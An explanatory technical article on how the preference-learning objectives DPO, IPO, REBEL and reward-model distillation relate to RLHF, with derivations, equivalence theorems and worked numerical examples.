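# How the offline preference objectives DPO, IPO and REBEL relate to one another and to reward-model distillation

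## What are these objectives, and what do they have in common?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), identity preference optimisation (IPO), REBEL and reward-model distillation are methods for training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. DPO and IPO learn from recorded judgements that one response is better than the other, while REBEL and reward-model distillation learn from numerical scores. All four date from 2023 and 2024 and simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind ChatGPT, by replacing most of it with a supervised loss. Each loss depends on the model only through one number, which measures how far training has moved the model's relative preference between two responses away from that of a reference model.

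A training example contains a prompt x, such as a forum post to summarise, and two candidate responses, y and y'. If a person or another model has judged them, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other. The language model is the policy, π. It assigns each complete response a probability π(y|x), the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). The reference policy, π_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The responses are drawn from a sampling distribution, μ, which may differ from π_ref. In the summarisation experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), for instance, people judged summaries from a different, though similarly trained, model.

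### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF learns a reward from human comparisons, then trains the policy to maximise it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Christiano and colleagues used this approach in 2017 for Atari games and simulated robots, training reward predictors on human comparisons between clips of behaviour.

Reward fitting comes first. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, under which every response has a score r(x,y) and the gap between two scores fixes the odds:

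p(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 3 gives it 95%, and no finite gap makes the preference certain. Developers fit r by maximum likelihood, minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the dataset. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

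Giving each response a single score is a substantive assumption about people, because such scores cannot represent a cycle in which people usually prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. A single score also doesn't settle whose preferences count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling many raters gives no neutral "human preference", only a score that depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss.

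The second stage is KL-regularised optimisation. The policy maximises

(expected reward of responses drawn from π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, so a large β keeps the model close to its starting point. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and because a policy trained without the penalty tends to give only a few high-scoring answers.

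Gradients can't pass through the discrete step of sampling text, so developers have usually used a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out in *REBEL* that PPO keeps four large models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a "critic" that estimates expected reward. They also note that PPO's results are sensitive to small implementation details.

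### The best policy, and the reward hidden in it

The second stage has an exact solution on paper. Fix a prompt, drop x from the notation, and allow π to be any distribution over a finite set of responses. Define

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The constant Z, the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for the reward in the KL-regularised objective, the π_ref terms cancel and the objective becomes

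β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt).

Only the last term depends on π. It is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at π = π_opt. So π_opt is the unique best policy for any finite reward and any positive β. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the full argument. The proof doesn't assume a preference model, and it holds regardless of how r was obtained.

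For example, suppose two possible responses, a and b, have reference probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards 0 and 1, and β = 0.5. The weights before normalisation are 0.6 and 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96, so the best policy picks a about 17% of the time and b about 83%. With β = 5, the same rewards would shift the probabilities only slightly from the reference, to about 55% and 45%.

For a real language model nobody can compute Z, since the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by using the formula in the other direction. Given a policy, they asked which reward it would be optimal for:

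r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the policy's implicit reward. The second is unknown, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to that prompt. This is why all these methods work on pairs. Cancelling the term loses nothing useful, since Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards differing only by a function of the prompt imply the same Bradley-Terry preferences and the same best policy.

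What survives the subtraction is the log-ratio margin:

h(y,y') = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − log(π(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)).

The best policy for a reward r satisfies βh(y,y') = r(x,y) − r(x,y') for every pair of responses y and y'. In the example above, h(b,a) = log(0.83/0.4) − log(0.17/0.6) ≈ 2, and multiplying by β = 0.5 gives the reward gap of 1.

Computing h takes four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference, and the reference pair can be cached. If training starts from π_ref, h is initially zero for every pair. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of h. Because h measures only how the two probabilities change relative to each other, it can rise even when both responses become less likely. For example, if training lowers the probability of y from 0.10 to 0.05 and that of y' from 0.10 to 0.01, h rises to log 5 ≈ 1.6.

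### Four losses built on the margin

| Method | Loss on one pair | Reference policy inside h | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh(y_w, y_l)) | π_ref, fixed | Pairs with a recorded winner |
| IPO | (h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))² | π_ref, fixed | Pairs with a recorded winner |
| REBEL | (h(y, y')/η − [r(y) − r(y')])² | π_t, the policy at the start of the current round | A reward function, and fresh responses each round |
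| Reward-model distillation | (βh(y, y') − [r(y) − r(y')])² | π_ref, fixed | Pairs without labels, plus a reward score for each response |

DPO takes the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model and replaces r with the implicit reward. With β = 0.1, the loss on a pair is log 2 ≈ 0.69 at the start of training and about 0.31 once h reaches 10. The loss keeps falling as h grows, so no finite value of h minimizes it for a single pair.

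IPO sets a stopping point. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes it as a regression in which the policy's log-ratio should exceed the reference's by a constant margin, 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, that margin is 5, so the odds of the winner against the loser should rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The loss penalizes overshooting this margin as much as undershooting it. The constant follows from an objective that rewards the policy for its probability of beating responses from μ.

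The other two losses set each pair's target to the difference between the two responses' rewards. If y scores 2.3 and y' scores 1.1, then βh (or h/η) should equal 1.2. The order of the responses doesn't matter, because swapping them reverses the sign of both terms inside the square. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate reward model, then distills it by training the policy to match its score differences. Gao and colleagues start from any reward function they can query and repeat the regression, each time making the fitted policy the new reference and sampling again.

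REBEL's step size η corresponds to 1/β, so a larger η allows a larger change in the policy. DPO's β and IPO's τ both set the strength of the pull towards the reference policy, but equal values do not give equal pull, because the penalty is weighed against a Bradley-Terry reward with no upper limit in DPO and against a probability, which cannot exceed one, in IPO. The original papers also use conflicting notation. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use τ for DPO's coefficient as well as IPO's, while Fisch and colleagues use μ for the distribution of prompts and ρ for the distribution of pairs.

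### Offline and online training

Offline training draws no new samples from the policy while it learns. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) uses this feature to define the family that includes DPO and IPO. In online training, the current policy generates new responses, which a reward model or a rater then judges. Data are on-policy if they come from the policy being trained, and off-policy otherwise.

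In their basic forms, DPO, IPO and distillation are all offline. Distillation also needs a reward model, but Fisch and colleagues score each response only once, before policy training begins, and scoring a finished text is much faster than generating one. Offline data can still be close to on-policy when training starts. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both responses from π_ref and then collecting labels. When they have only an existing dataset and not the model that produced it, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use that as π_ref, to narrow the gap between μ and π_ref.

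REBEL is less clearly an offline method. In the published algorithm, one response in each pair always comes from the current policy, while the other may come from the current policy or a fixed dataset. But its loss is also well defined on a fixed set of pairs with a fixed reference, and in that form it can be compared with the other three.

Lambert reports that online reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO and its variants in several comparisons, but that developers of leading models still use these offline methods widely because they are simple to run.

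### Three meanings of "equivalent"

Papers in this area often call two methods equivalent, or call one a special case of the other. Such a claim can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

Two objectives have the **same loss formula** if their losses are identical after renaming symbols. For example, replacing π_t with π_ref and η with 1/β turns the REBEL row of the table into the distillation row. We can verify this with algebra, but experiments that use the same formula can still differ in their pairs, their reward and their schedule for updating the reference.

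Two losses have the **same population solution** if they have the same minimising policy given unlimited data and a policy free to take any form, though their formulas may look quite different. For example, the distillation loss could use an absolute value instead of a square. If the pairs cover every response, both versions reach zero at the same policy, π_opt, although their gradients differ everywhere else. A claim that two losses share a solution needs a proof, which requires assumptions about how people form preferences, what the policy can represent and which responses the data cover. If some responses never appear in the pairs, even one loss can have many minimisers.

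Two procedures give the **same trained model** if they produce models that behave alike when run on a finite dataset with a real network and a limited number of steps. Only experiments can show this, and a shared population solution is weak evidence for it.

DPO shows how much the last two can differ. Rafailov and colleagues derive it as another way to solve the KL-regularised problem that PPO tries to solve. They then trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and measured the reward each method reached at a given KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. PPO is sensitive to implementation, so the size of that gap may be due as much to the particular PPO code as to the method. Still, the two methods produced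 different models despite sharing an objective. Rafailov and colleagues' claim that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF is therefore about the population solution, and it holds only to the extent that its assumptions do.

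## When does DPO give the same policy as RLHF?

DPO and RLHF have the same population solution if they use the same preference data, the policy can represent any distribution over responses, and the preference pairs cover every response. This holds even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The two solutions generally differ when the policy is a real network, because it can't represent every distribution over responses.

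### Deriving the DPO loss

The first stage of RLHF searches for the reward that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss. DPO makes the same search, but writes each reward as a policy's implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Every policy with the same support as π_ref, meaning that it gives positive probability to the same responses, is optimal for some reward of this form. Substituting it cancels the prompt term and leaves a loss on the policy:

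L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(βh(y_w,y_l))].

DPO needs no second stage, because the fitted policy is already the best one for the fitted reward. The same substitution works for any loss that depends only on reward differences within a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues use it to extend DPO to rankings of several responses under the Plackett-Luce model, which reduces to Bradley-Terry for two responses.

To find the margin at which the loss is lowest, we need to count both possible outcomes of a comparison. If y beats y' with probability p, the expected loss on the pair is

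−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh), where h = h(y,y').

Its derivative with respect to h is −β(p − σ(βh)), which is zero when σ(βh) = p. For a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5, p is 0.73 and the minimum is at h = 2, the margin of the best policy in the earlier example. The minimum is at a finite h only because the weaker response is sometimes preferred.

On a single labelled pair, a DPO gradient step raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l), with weight βσ(−βh). The weight is largest when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

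### The equivalence theorem

The theorem depends on a one-to-one match between finite rewards and policies with the same support as π_ref, where rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt count as the same. The match holds because exactly one version of each reward satisfies Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) = 1, and Rafailov and colleagues show that this version is the implicit reward. In the earlier example, with reference probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and β = 0.5, the rewards 0 and 1 become −0.63 and 0.37, which are still 1 apart.

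Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the most general version of the theorem in an appendix, as their Proposition 4. In the notation used here, it says:

*Suppose some finite reward r_fit minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on a given distribution of labelled pairs. Then the policy that maximises expected r_fit minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref) also minimises the DPO loss on the same pairs, whether or not the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model.*

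To prove this, let π_r be the best policy for a reward r. The Bradley-Terry loss at r equals the DPO loss at π_r, because the DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the reward written in terms of its best policy. Suppose some policy π' had a lower DPO loss than the best policy for r_fit. The implicit reward of π' would then have a lower Bradley-Terry loss than r_fit, which is impossible because r_fit minimises that loss. The same argument in reverse shows that every policy minimising the DPO loss is the best policy for some reward that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss.

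DPO and RLHF can give the same policy even when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, although Rafailov and colleagues assumed this model in their derivation and many later papers list it as a condition for equivalence. If preferences do follow the model and the pairs cover all the responses, the fitted reward equals the true one up to a constant, however often each pair appears. When the model is wrong, both methods give the best policy for a compromise reward, which depends on how often each pair appears.

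When preferences form a cycle, the policy that RLHF and DPO produce can depend on how often each pair is compared. Suppose people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each 80% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common in the dataset, the best-fitting rewards are equal, so both methods leave the policy at π_ref. Now suppose people's preferences stay the same, but the dataset has eight times as many comparisons of a with b as of either other pair. The fitted reward of a is then about 1.08 higher than that of b, with c halfway between them. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, both methods give a policy that chooses a 52% of the time, c 30% and b 18%.

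Some related claims also depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption. For example, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues need it to show that RLHF and DPO are special cases of ΨPO, the family of objectives from which they derive IPO.

### What the other assumptions rule out

The theorem requires the same preference data for both methods. In practice the data often differ, because RLHF can also use unlabelled prompts, with the policy generating responses and the reward model scoring them. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment, PPO trained on extra unlabelled forum posts that DPO didn't use. An unrestricted DPO policy would learn nothing about such prompts, so any effect of DPO training on them depends on how the network generalises. DPO did not seem to suffer in this case. On news articles, a new kind of text for both models, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36%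 of the time and PPO's 26% of the time.

The solution is unique when μ has **full support**, meaning that it gives every response a positive probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, only two of which μ produces. They use the IPO loss, but the argument also applies to DPO, because both losses fix only the ratio of the two sampled responses' probabilities, so the third response's probability can take any value. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't constrain that response's reward either, so DPO and RLHF still have the same set of solutions, but two training runs may reach different ones. The comparisons must also link all the responses, directly or through other responses. If a dataset compares a with b and c with d, but neither a nor b with c or d, it doesn't determine the reward of a relative to that of c.

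**Exact optimisation** is needed because the theorem compares only the minima of the two losses. The theorem also assumes that a finite minimum exists, but the losses often have none on a finite dataset with one label per pair. In practice, developers often regularise reward models or stop training them early, so the reward that RLHF uses is not an exact minimiser either.

The remaining assumption is that the reward class and the policy class match, which is possible even when both are restricted. If RLHF could choose only among the implicit rewards of a given network, the same proof would hold, because the network can represent the best policy for each of those rewards. But RLHF normally trains a separate reward model, which can represent rewards that the policy network can't express with any setting of its parameters.

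### When the policy cannot express the true reward

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes this mismatch geometrically. Suppose there are m combinations of prompt and response. A reward assigns a number to each, so it is a point in m-dimensional space. Each setting of a policy's d parameters gives one implicit reward, and together these rewards form a surface of at most d dimensions. For a language model, m is far larger than d because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so the true reward r* will usually lie off the surface.

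Gopalan and colleagues assume that preferences do follow a Bradley-Terry model with reward r*. They show that DPO then finds the point r on the surface that minimises

Σ n(y,y') × KL(p*(y ≻ y') ‖ p_r(y ≻ y')),

where n(y,y') is the number of times the dataset compares the pair, p* is the true preference probability and p_r is the probability that r implies. The result follows because the expected DPO loss on each pair is this KL divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy. If r* is on the surface, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't matter, provided the pairs cover the responses. If r* is off the surface, some pairs must fit badly. The counts then decide which ones, because DPO fits the common pairs at the expense of the rare ones.

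The example has one prompt and three responses, best, middle and worst, with rewards 3, 2 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^(−θ) for best, e^θ for middle and 1 for worst. The reference policy has θ = 0, which makes it uniform. Changing θ to make best more likely relative to worst makes middle less likely relative to worst, and vice versa.

If almost all comparisons are between middle and worst, DPO fits their reward gap of 1. The log-ratio margin for this pair is θ, so DPO sets θ = 1/β. This correctly makes middle more likely, but it also makes best less likely. The table shows the results for β = 2 under several mixes of comparisons, along with the policy that RLHF would choose from the same one-parameter class given the exact r*.

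| Policy | θ | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs middle against worst | 0.50 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.88 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs best against middle | −0.25 | 42% | 25% | 33% | 2.09 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs best against worst | −1.00 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 2.42 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | −0.21 | 41% | 27% | 33% | 2.08 |
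| RLHF with the exact reward | −0.33 | 45% | 23% | 32% | 2.13 |

With mostly middle-worst pairs, DPO ends with a lower average reward than the reference policy it started from. RLHF with an accurate reward can't do this, even in a restricted policy class, because it could always keep the reference policy, which has no KL penalty. Any policy that scores at least as well after the penalty must have at least as high an average reward. With mostly best-worst pairs, DPO gets the highest average reward in the table, but it moves so far from the reference that its score after the KL penalty is 1.89, below the reference's 2.00.

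The example already assumes unlimited comparisons and exact minimisation, so more data or a better optimiser wouldn't help. A reference policy with broader coverage wouldn't help either, because this one gives every response a probability of one third. In 2024, Song and colleagues proposed a coverage condition that limits how far any policy's probabilities can rise above the reference's. Gopalan and colleagues use the example to show that this condition doesn't guarantee that DPO finds the best policy.

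The worst failure depends on an unbalanced dataset, though. If both responses in each pair came independently from the uniform reference policy, all three pairs would be equally common and DPO would move in the right direction. The example shows that DPO can fail in this way, but not how often it does so with language models. Public preference datasets often mix responses from several models, so there is little reason to expect their pair counts to prevent this failure.

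### How AuxDPO tries to repair the mismatch

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy starts from what RLHF does in a restricted policy class. When β is large, the best policy stays close to the reference, and they can approximate the expected reward by a straight line and the KL penalty by a quadratic. The best parameters are then approximately

θ_0 + (1/β) F⁺g, with g = E[r(y) ∇log π_ref(y)].

Here θ_0 is the reference policy's parameter vector, the expectation is over responses from π_ref, and F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy. This is a natural gradient step, a standard update in reinforcement learning. The reward affects the step only through g, which has one entry per parameter.

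Two rewards with the same g therefore lead to the same policy. Their difference, δ, satisfies E[δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y)] = 0, which means that δ is in the null space of the policy's gradients. For an unrestricted policy, the only such differences are constants added to all the rewards for a prompt. A restricted policy has many more. In the three-response example, listing best first, the true reward splits into two parts:

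(3, 2, 1) = (0.5, −0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1).

The first part is an implicit reward, which the policy can express by setting θ = −1/(2β). The second part has no effect on the RLHF solution, because the policy can only raise the probability of best by lowering that of middle, and this part gives both the same reward. DPO gives a different policy because it fits θ to both parts.

AuxDPO gives the second part variables of its own. It adds an auxiliary number δ for each response and minimises

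−log σ(βh(y_w,y_l) + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l)),

subject to the condition that δ stays in the null space. The policy and δ together can express any reward, so they can fit every pair exactly and the pair counts no longer matter. In the example, AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.25 when β = 2, whichever pairs are most common. The exact RLHF answer is −0.33. The gap comes from the approximation, and Gopalan and colleagues prove that the solutions agree only as β becomes large.

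For a language model, AuxDPO's training loss has one δ for each response in the dataset and replaces the null-space condition with a penalty on the average of δ ∇log π_ref. But a large model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the responses' gradients will usually be linearly independent. Then only δ = 0 satisfies the condition exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues apply the penalty batch by batch and keep δ away from zero with a normalisation or a minimum size. They therefore train a relaxed version of the method in their theorem, and the theorem doesn't guarantee its results.

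Even so, AuxDPO outperformed DPO in experiments on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In all twelve comparisons, models trained with AuxDPO more often gave the preferred response a higher score than the rejected one. IPO beat AuxDPO in one comparison. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% correctly before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, it reached 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro's own questions, it reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

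Gopalan and colleagues tested the theory more directly by varying how many of the network's parameters they trained. Training fewer parameters gives a smaller surface and, presumably, a worse mismatch. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, but it often did better when they trained all the parameters too. The extra δ terms could help for other reasons, such as absorbing noisy labels, and the experiments don't separate these explanations.

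### Does equivalence depend on the reference policy?

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different challenge. It keeps the unrestricted policy class and the Bradley-Terry model, and adds a condition on the reference policy. It claims that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the RLHF solution gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

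From the formula for the best policy,

log(π_opt(y_w)/π_opt(y_l)) = log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) + (r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β.

The left side is positive only if the reference policy's bias towards y_l is smaller than the reward gap divided by β. If the bias is larger, the KL penalty outweighs the reward, and the best policy still favours the response that people like less. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO then has a different goal from RLHF, because it improves on the reference policy without ever ranking the pair correctly.

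The formula is right, but a bad reference policy doesn't make DPO and RLHF give different policies. Suppose that β = 1 and a prompt has just two responses, with a reward gap of 1, so people prefer y_w 73% of the time. The table shows the probability that each method gives to y_w.

| Reference probability of y_w | Yang and colleagues' condition | RLHF with the true reward | DPO, y_w wins 73% of comparisons | DPO, y_w wins every comparison |
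|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fails | 23% | 23% | Approaches 100% |
| 50% | Holds | 73% | 73% | Approaches 100% |

When the labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities, DPO matches RLHF in both rows. When y_w wins every comparison, DPO departs from the true-reward solution in both rows. The result therefore depends on the labels, not on the condition on the reference. A reward model trained on those one-sided labels would also diverge, and so would RLHF using that model.

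The proof of the "if and only if" claim changes its assumption about the preference labels partway through. To show that the condition is sufficient, Yang and colleagues use Bradley-Terry probabilities for the labels, under which the RLHF solution minimises the DPO loss. To show that it is necessary, they take a pair on which y_w always wins and point out that increasing its margin slightly beyond the RLHF solution's lowers the loss. This step never uses the assumption that the condition fails, so it would also work when the condition holds, and would then contradict the first half of the proof.

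So the result does not contradict the equivalence theorem, which places no such requirement on the reference policy. Yang and colleagues state in an appendix that DPO's algebraic substitution is valid whichever response the RLHF solution favours. They also say that RLHF itself ends up preferring the rejected response in the problem cases. Their condition concerns whether the policy that both methods target ranks each pair as people do. If that policy doesn't, the problem is in the KL-regularised objective, and switching from DPO to RLHF wouldn't fix it.

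In practice, many preference pairs can violate the condition. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% did. The reference policy's log-probability gap between the two responses had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward term averaged only 0.20. Part of that spread probably reflects length, since a long answer can be far less probable than a short one even when the model writes good long answers. A violation therefore doesn't always mean the model tends to produce bad text.

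They also deliberately worsened the reference policy by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the remainder. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another model judges the answers, DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Their method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. CPO adds a term to the RLHF objective that directly rewards a higher probability for y_w relative to y_l, so its target policy differs from that of both DPO and standard RLHF. The results suggest that this can help when the reference is poor. They don't show that DPO and RLHF diverge in that case, because the experiment didn't include an RLHF run from the same worsened references.

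## What does IPO optimise, and how is its loss derived?

IPO maximises the policy's win rate against the sampling distribution μ, minus τ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The win rate is defined whether or not preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so IPO doesn't need to assume they do. It does require both responses in each pair to be sampled independently from the same μ, and its solution generally changes with μ.

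### The ΨPO objective

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from a family of objectives called Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO. Each member of the family has its own non-decreasing function Ψ, which turns a preference probability into a number. For each prompt, the policy maximises

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y' from μ.

The policy is therefore competing against a fixed opponent, μ. Averaging over the opponent's responses gives each response y a single score,

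g(y) = E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))], with y' drawn from μ.

This score works like any other reward, so the earlier formula gives the best policy as π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ), normalised to sum to one.

RLHF and DPO correspond to the logit function, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), which converts a probability into log-odds. If preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model with reward r, the log-odds that y beats y' are r(y) − r(y'), so

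g(y) = r(y) − E[r(y')], with y' drawn from μ.

The second term is the same for every y, so it cancels in the normalisation. Logit ΨPO therefore has the same optimal policy as RLHF with reward r and β = τ. By the equivalence theorem, DPO shares that optimal policy if the pairs cover every response.

Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, logit ΨPO and DPO are different problems. Suppose a always beats b, b always beats c, c always beats a, and all pairs are equally common. DPO then leaves the policy at π_ref, as in the earlier cycle, but the logit objective is undefined because each response's average score includes both +∞ and −∞.

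Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, arrive at the first term of ΨPO differently, by asking how to evaluate a model using preference comparisons alone. They require that a response score higher when people are more likely to prefer it, and that prompts, responses and competing responses count in proportion to how often they occur. They prove that the only measures meeting both requirements are averages of an increasing function of the preference probability, but the theorem doesn't determine which function to use.

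### Why near-certain preferences overpower the KL penalty

Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. If people always prefer y to y', the log-odds are infinite, and the best policy never produces y', however large τ is.

The table compares the logit with the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, for a prompt with only two responses and uniform μ and π_ref. The logit is four times as steep as the identity at q = 50%, so τ is four times as large for the logit in the table. The two functions then have nearly the same effect when preferences are weak.

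| How often people prefer y | Best policy's probability of y, logit with τ = 10 | Best policy's probability of y, identity with τ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 80% | 53.5% | 53.0% |
| 99% | 61.3% | 54.9% |
| 99.99% | 71.5% | 55.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 55.0% |

Few real preferences are completely certain, but small samples often make them look that way. If people prefer y to the alternative 80% of the time and three of them compare the two, there is a 51% chance that all three choose y. With a single label, the observed preference rate is always 0% or 100%.

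Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore recommend a bounded Ψ, and the identity is the simplest choice. Scores then lie between 0 and 1, so the best policy's log-ratio margin between two responses can't exceed 1/τ. A large enough τ keeps the policy close to π_ref, however certain people are in their preferences.

Whether the identity produces better language models is less clear. Zhang and Ranganath used PPO, rather than IPO's own loss, to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with the identity, logarithm and logit as Ψ. They tried four KL coefficients, three ways of estimating preferences and two datasets, and no function did best in every setting. With a Bradley-Terry reward model and a coefficient of 0.1, the model trained with the logit beat the starting model 66.7% of the time on OpenAssistant data, against 54.3% for the identity. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, both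 won about 70% of the time. The final training loss predicted win rates better than the choice of Ψ did. Results varied erratically between coefficients, so PPO's optimisation problems could have hidden a real difference between the functions.

### From the objective to a squared loss

With the identity as Ψ, the score g(y) is the win rate p(y≻μ), and the objective becomes

p(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

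where p(π ≻ μ) is the probability that a response from π beats one from μ. The solution is

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(p(y≻μ)/τ) / Z.

A developer could estimate each response's win rate and run RLHF with that as the reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid both the reward model and reinforcement learning, so they turned the solution into a supervised loss.

Since the win rate acts as the reward here, the best policy satisfies

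h(y,y') = (p(y≻μ) − p(y'≻μ))/τ

for every pair. This is a set of equations with the policy as the unknown, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call root-finding problems. To solve them all at once, they minimise the average squared error:

L(π) = E[(h(y,y') − (p(y≻μ) − p(y'≻μ))/τ)²], with y and y' drawn independently from μ.

The best policy makes every term zero, so it minimises L. L has no other local or global minima if μ and π_ref have the same support and π ranges over policies with that support (Theorem 2 of the IPO paper).

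The proof gives every response a free score s(y) and sets π(y) proportional to e^(s(y)). The margin h(y,y') is then s(y) − s(y') plus a constant, which makes L a quadratic function of the scores. Its second-order part is

Σ μ(y)μ(y')(s(y) − s(y'))².

This is positive for any change to the scores except adding the same amount to all of them, which leaves the policy unchanged. So only one policy can minimise L.

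The support condition is needed because L doesn't determine the probability of a response that π_ref can produce but μ never does, and h is undefined for a response that μ can produce but π_ref cannot. The theorem also treats each complete response's score as a free variable, but a language model computes its scores from shared weights, and L is generally not convex in those weights.

Even when the loss and the objective share a solution, reducing the loss can make the objective worse. Zhang and Ranganath therefore classify ΨPO as direct win-rate optimisation, but not IPO's offline loss. For example, suppose μ and π_ref both produce a and b 49.5% of the time each and c 1% of the time. People prefer a to b 80% of the time and never prefer c to either. With τ = 0.1, the reference policy has a loss L of 4.9 and a win rate against μ of 50%. A policy that chooses a 25% of the time, b 1% and c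 74% has a loss of only 2.6, but its win rate is 17%. Its loss is lower because it gets the relative odds of a and b exactly right, and pairs containing c are too rare to outweigh that. Training needn't pass through such a policy, but a falling loss isn't enough to show that the model is improving.

### Replacing win rates with recorded labels

The loss L still contains win rates that nobody knows. A preference dataset contains only labels, each recording which of two responses one person chose. Let I be 1 if y beat y' and 0 otherwise. The population IPO loss replaces the difference in win rates with this single label:

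E[(h(y,y') − I/τ)²].

Proposition 3 of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues shows that this replacement changes the loss only by a constant once we average over all pairs, although it looks wrong for any individual pair. For example, if y and y' are equally good, the difference in their win rates is 0, but I averages 0.5.

To see why, we expand both squares. The h² terms are identical, and the squared targets don't depend on the policy, so only the cross-terms need to match. Let u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h(y,y') = u(y) − u(y'), and let w(y) = p(y≻μ).

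For the loss with labels, the cross-term is E[u(y)I] − E[u(y')I]. If we fix y and average over y', the average of I is y's win rate, w(y). If we fix y' and average over y, it is the chance that y' loses, 1 − w(y'). Since y and y' have the same distribution, we can write both parts in terms of y:

E[u(y)w(y)] − E[u(y)(1 − w(y))] = E[u(y)(2w(y) − 1)].

For the loss with win rates, independence lets us split the mixed products:

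E[(u(y) − u(y'))(w(y) − w(y'))] = 2E[u(y)w(y)] − 2E[u(y)]E[w(y)].

The average win rate E[w(y)] is 1/2, because two independent draws from the same distribution are equally likely to win. Substituting this value gives E[u(y)(2w(y) − 1)] again, so the cross-terms match.

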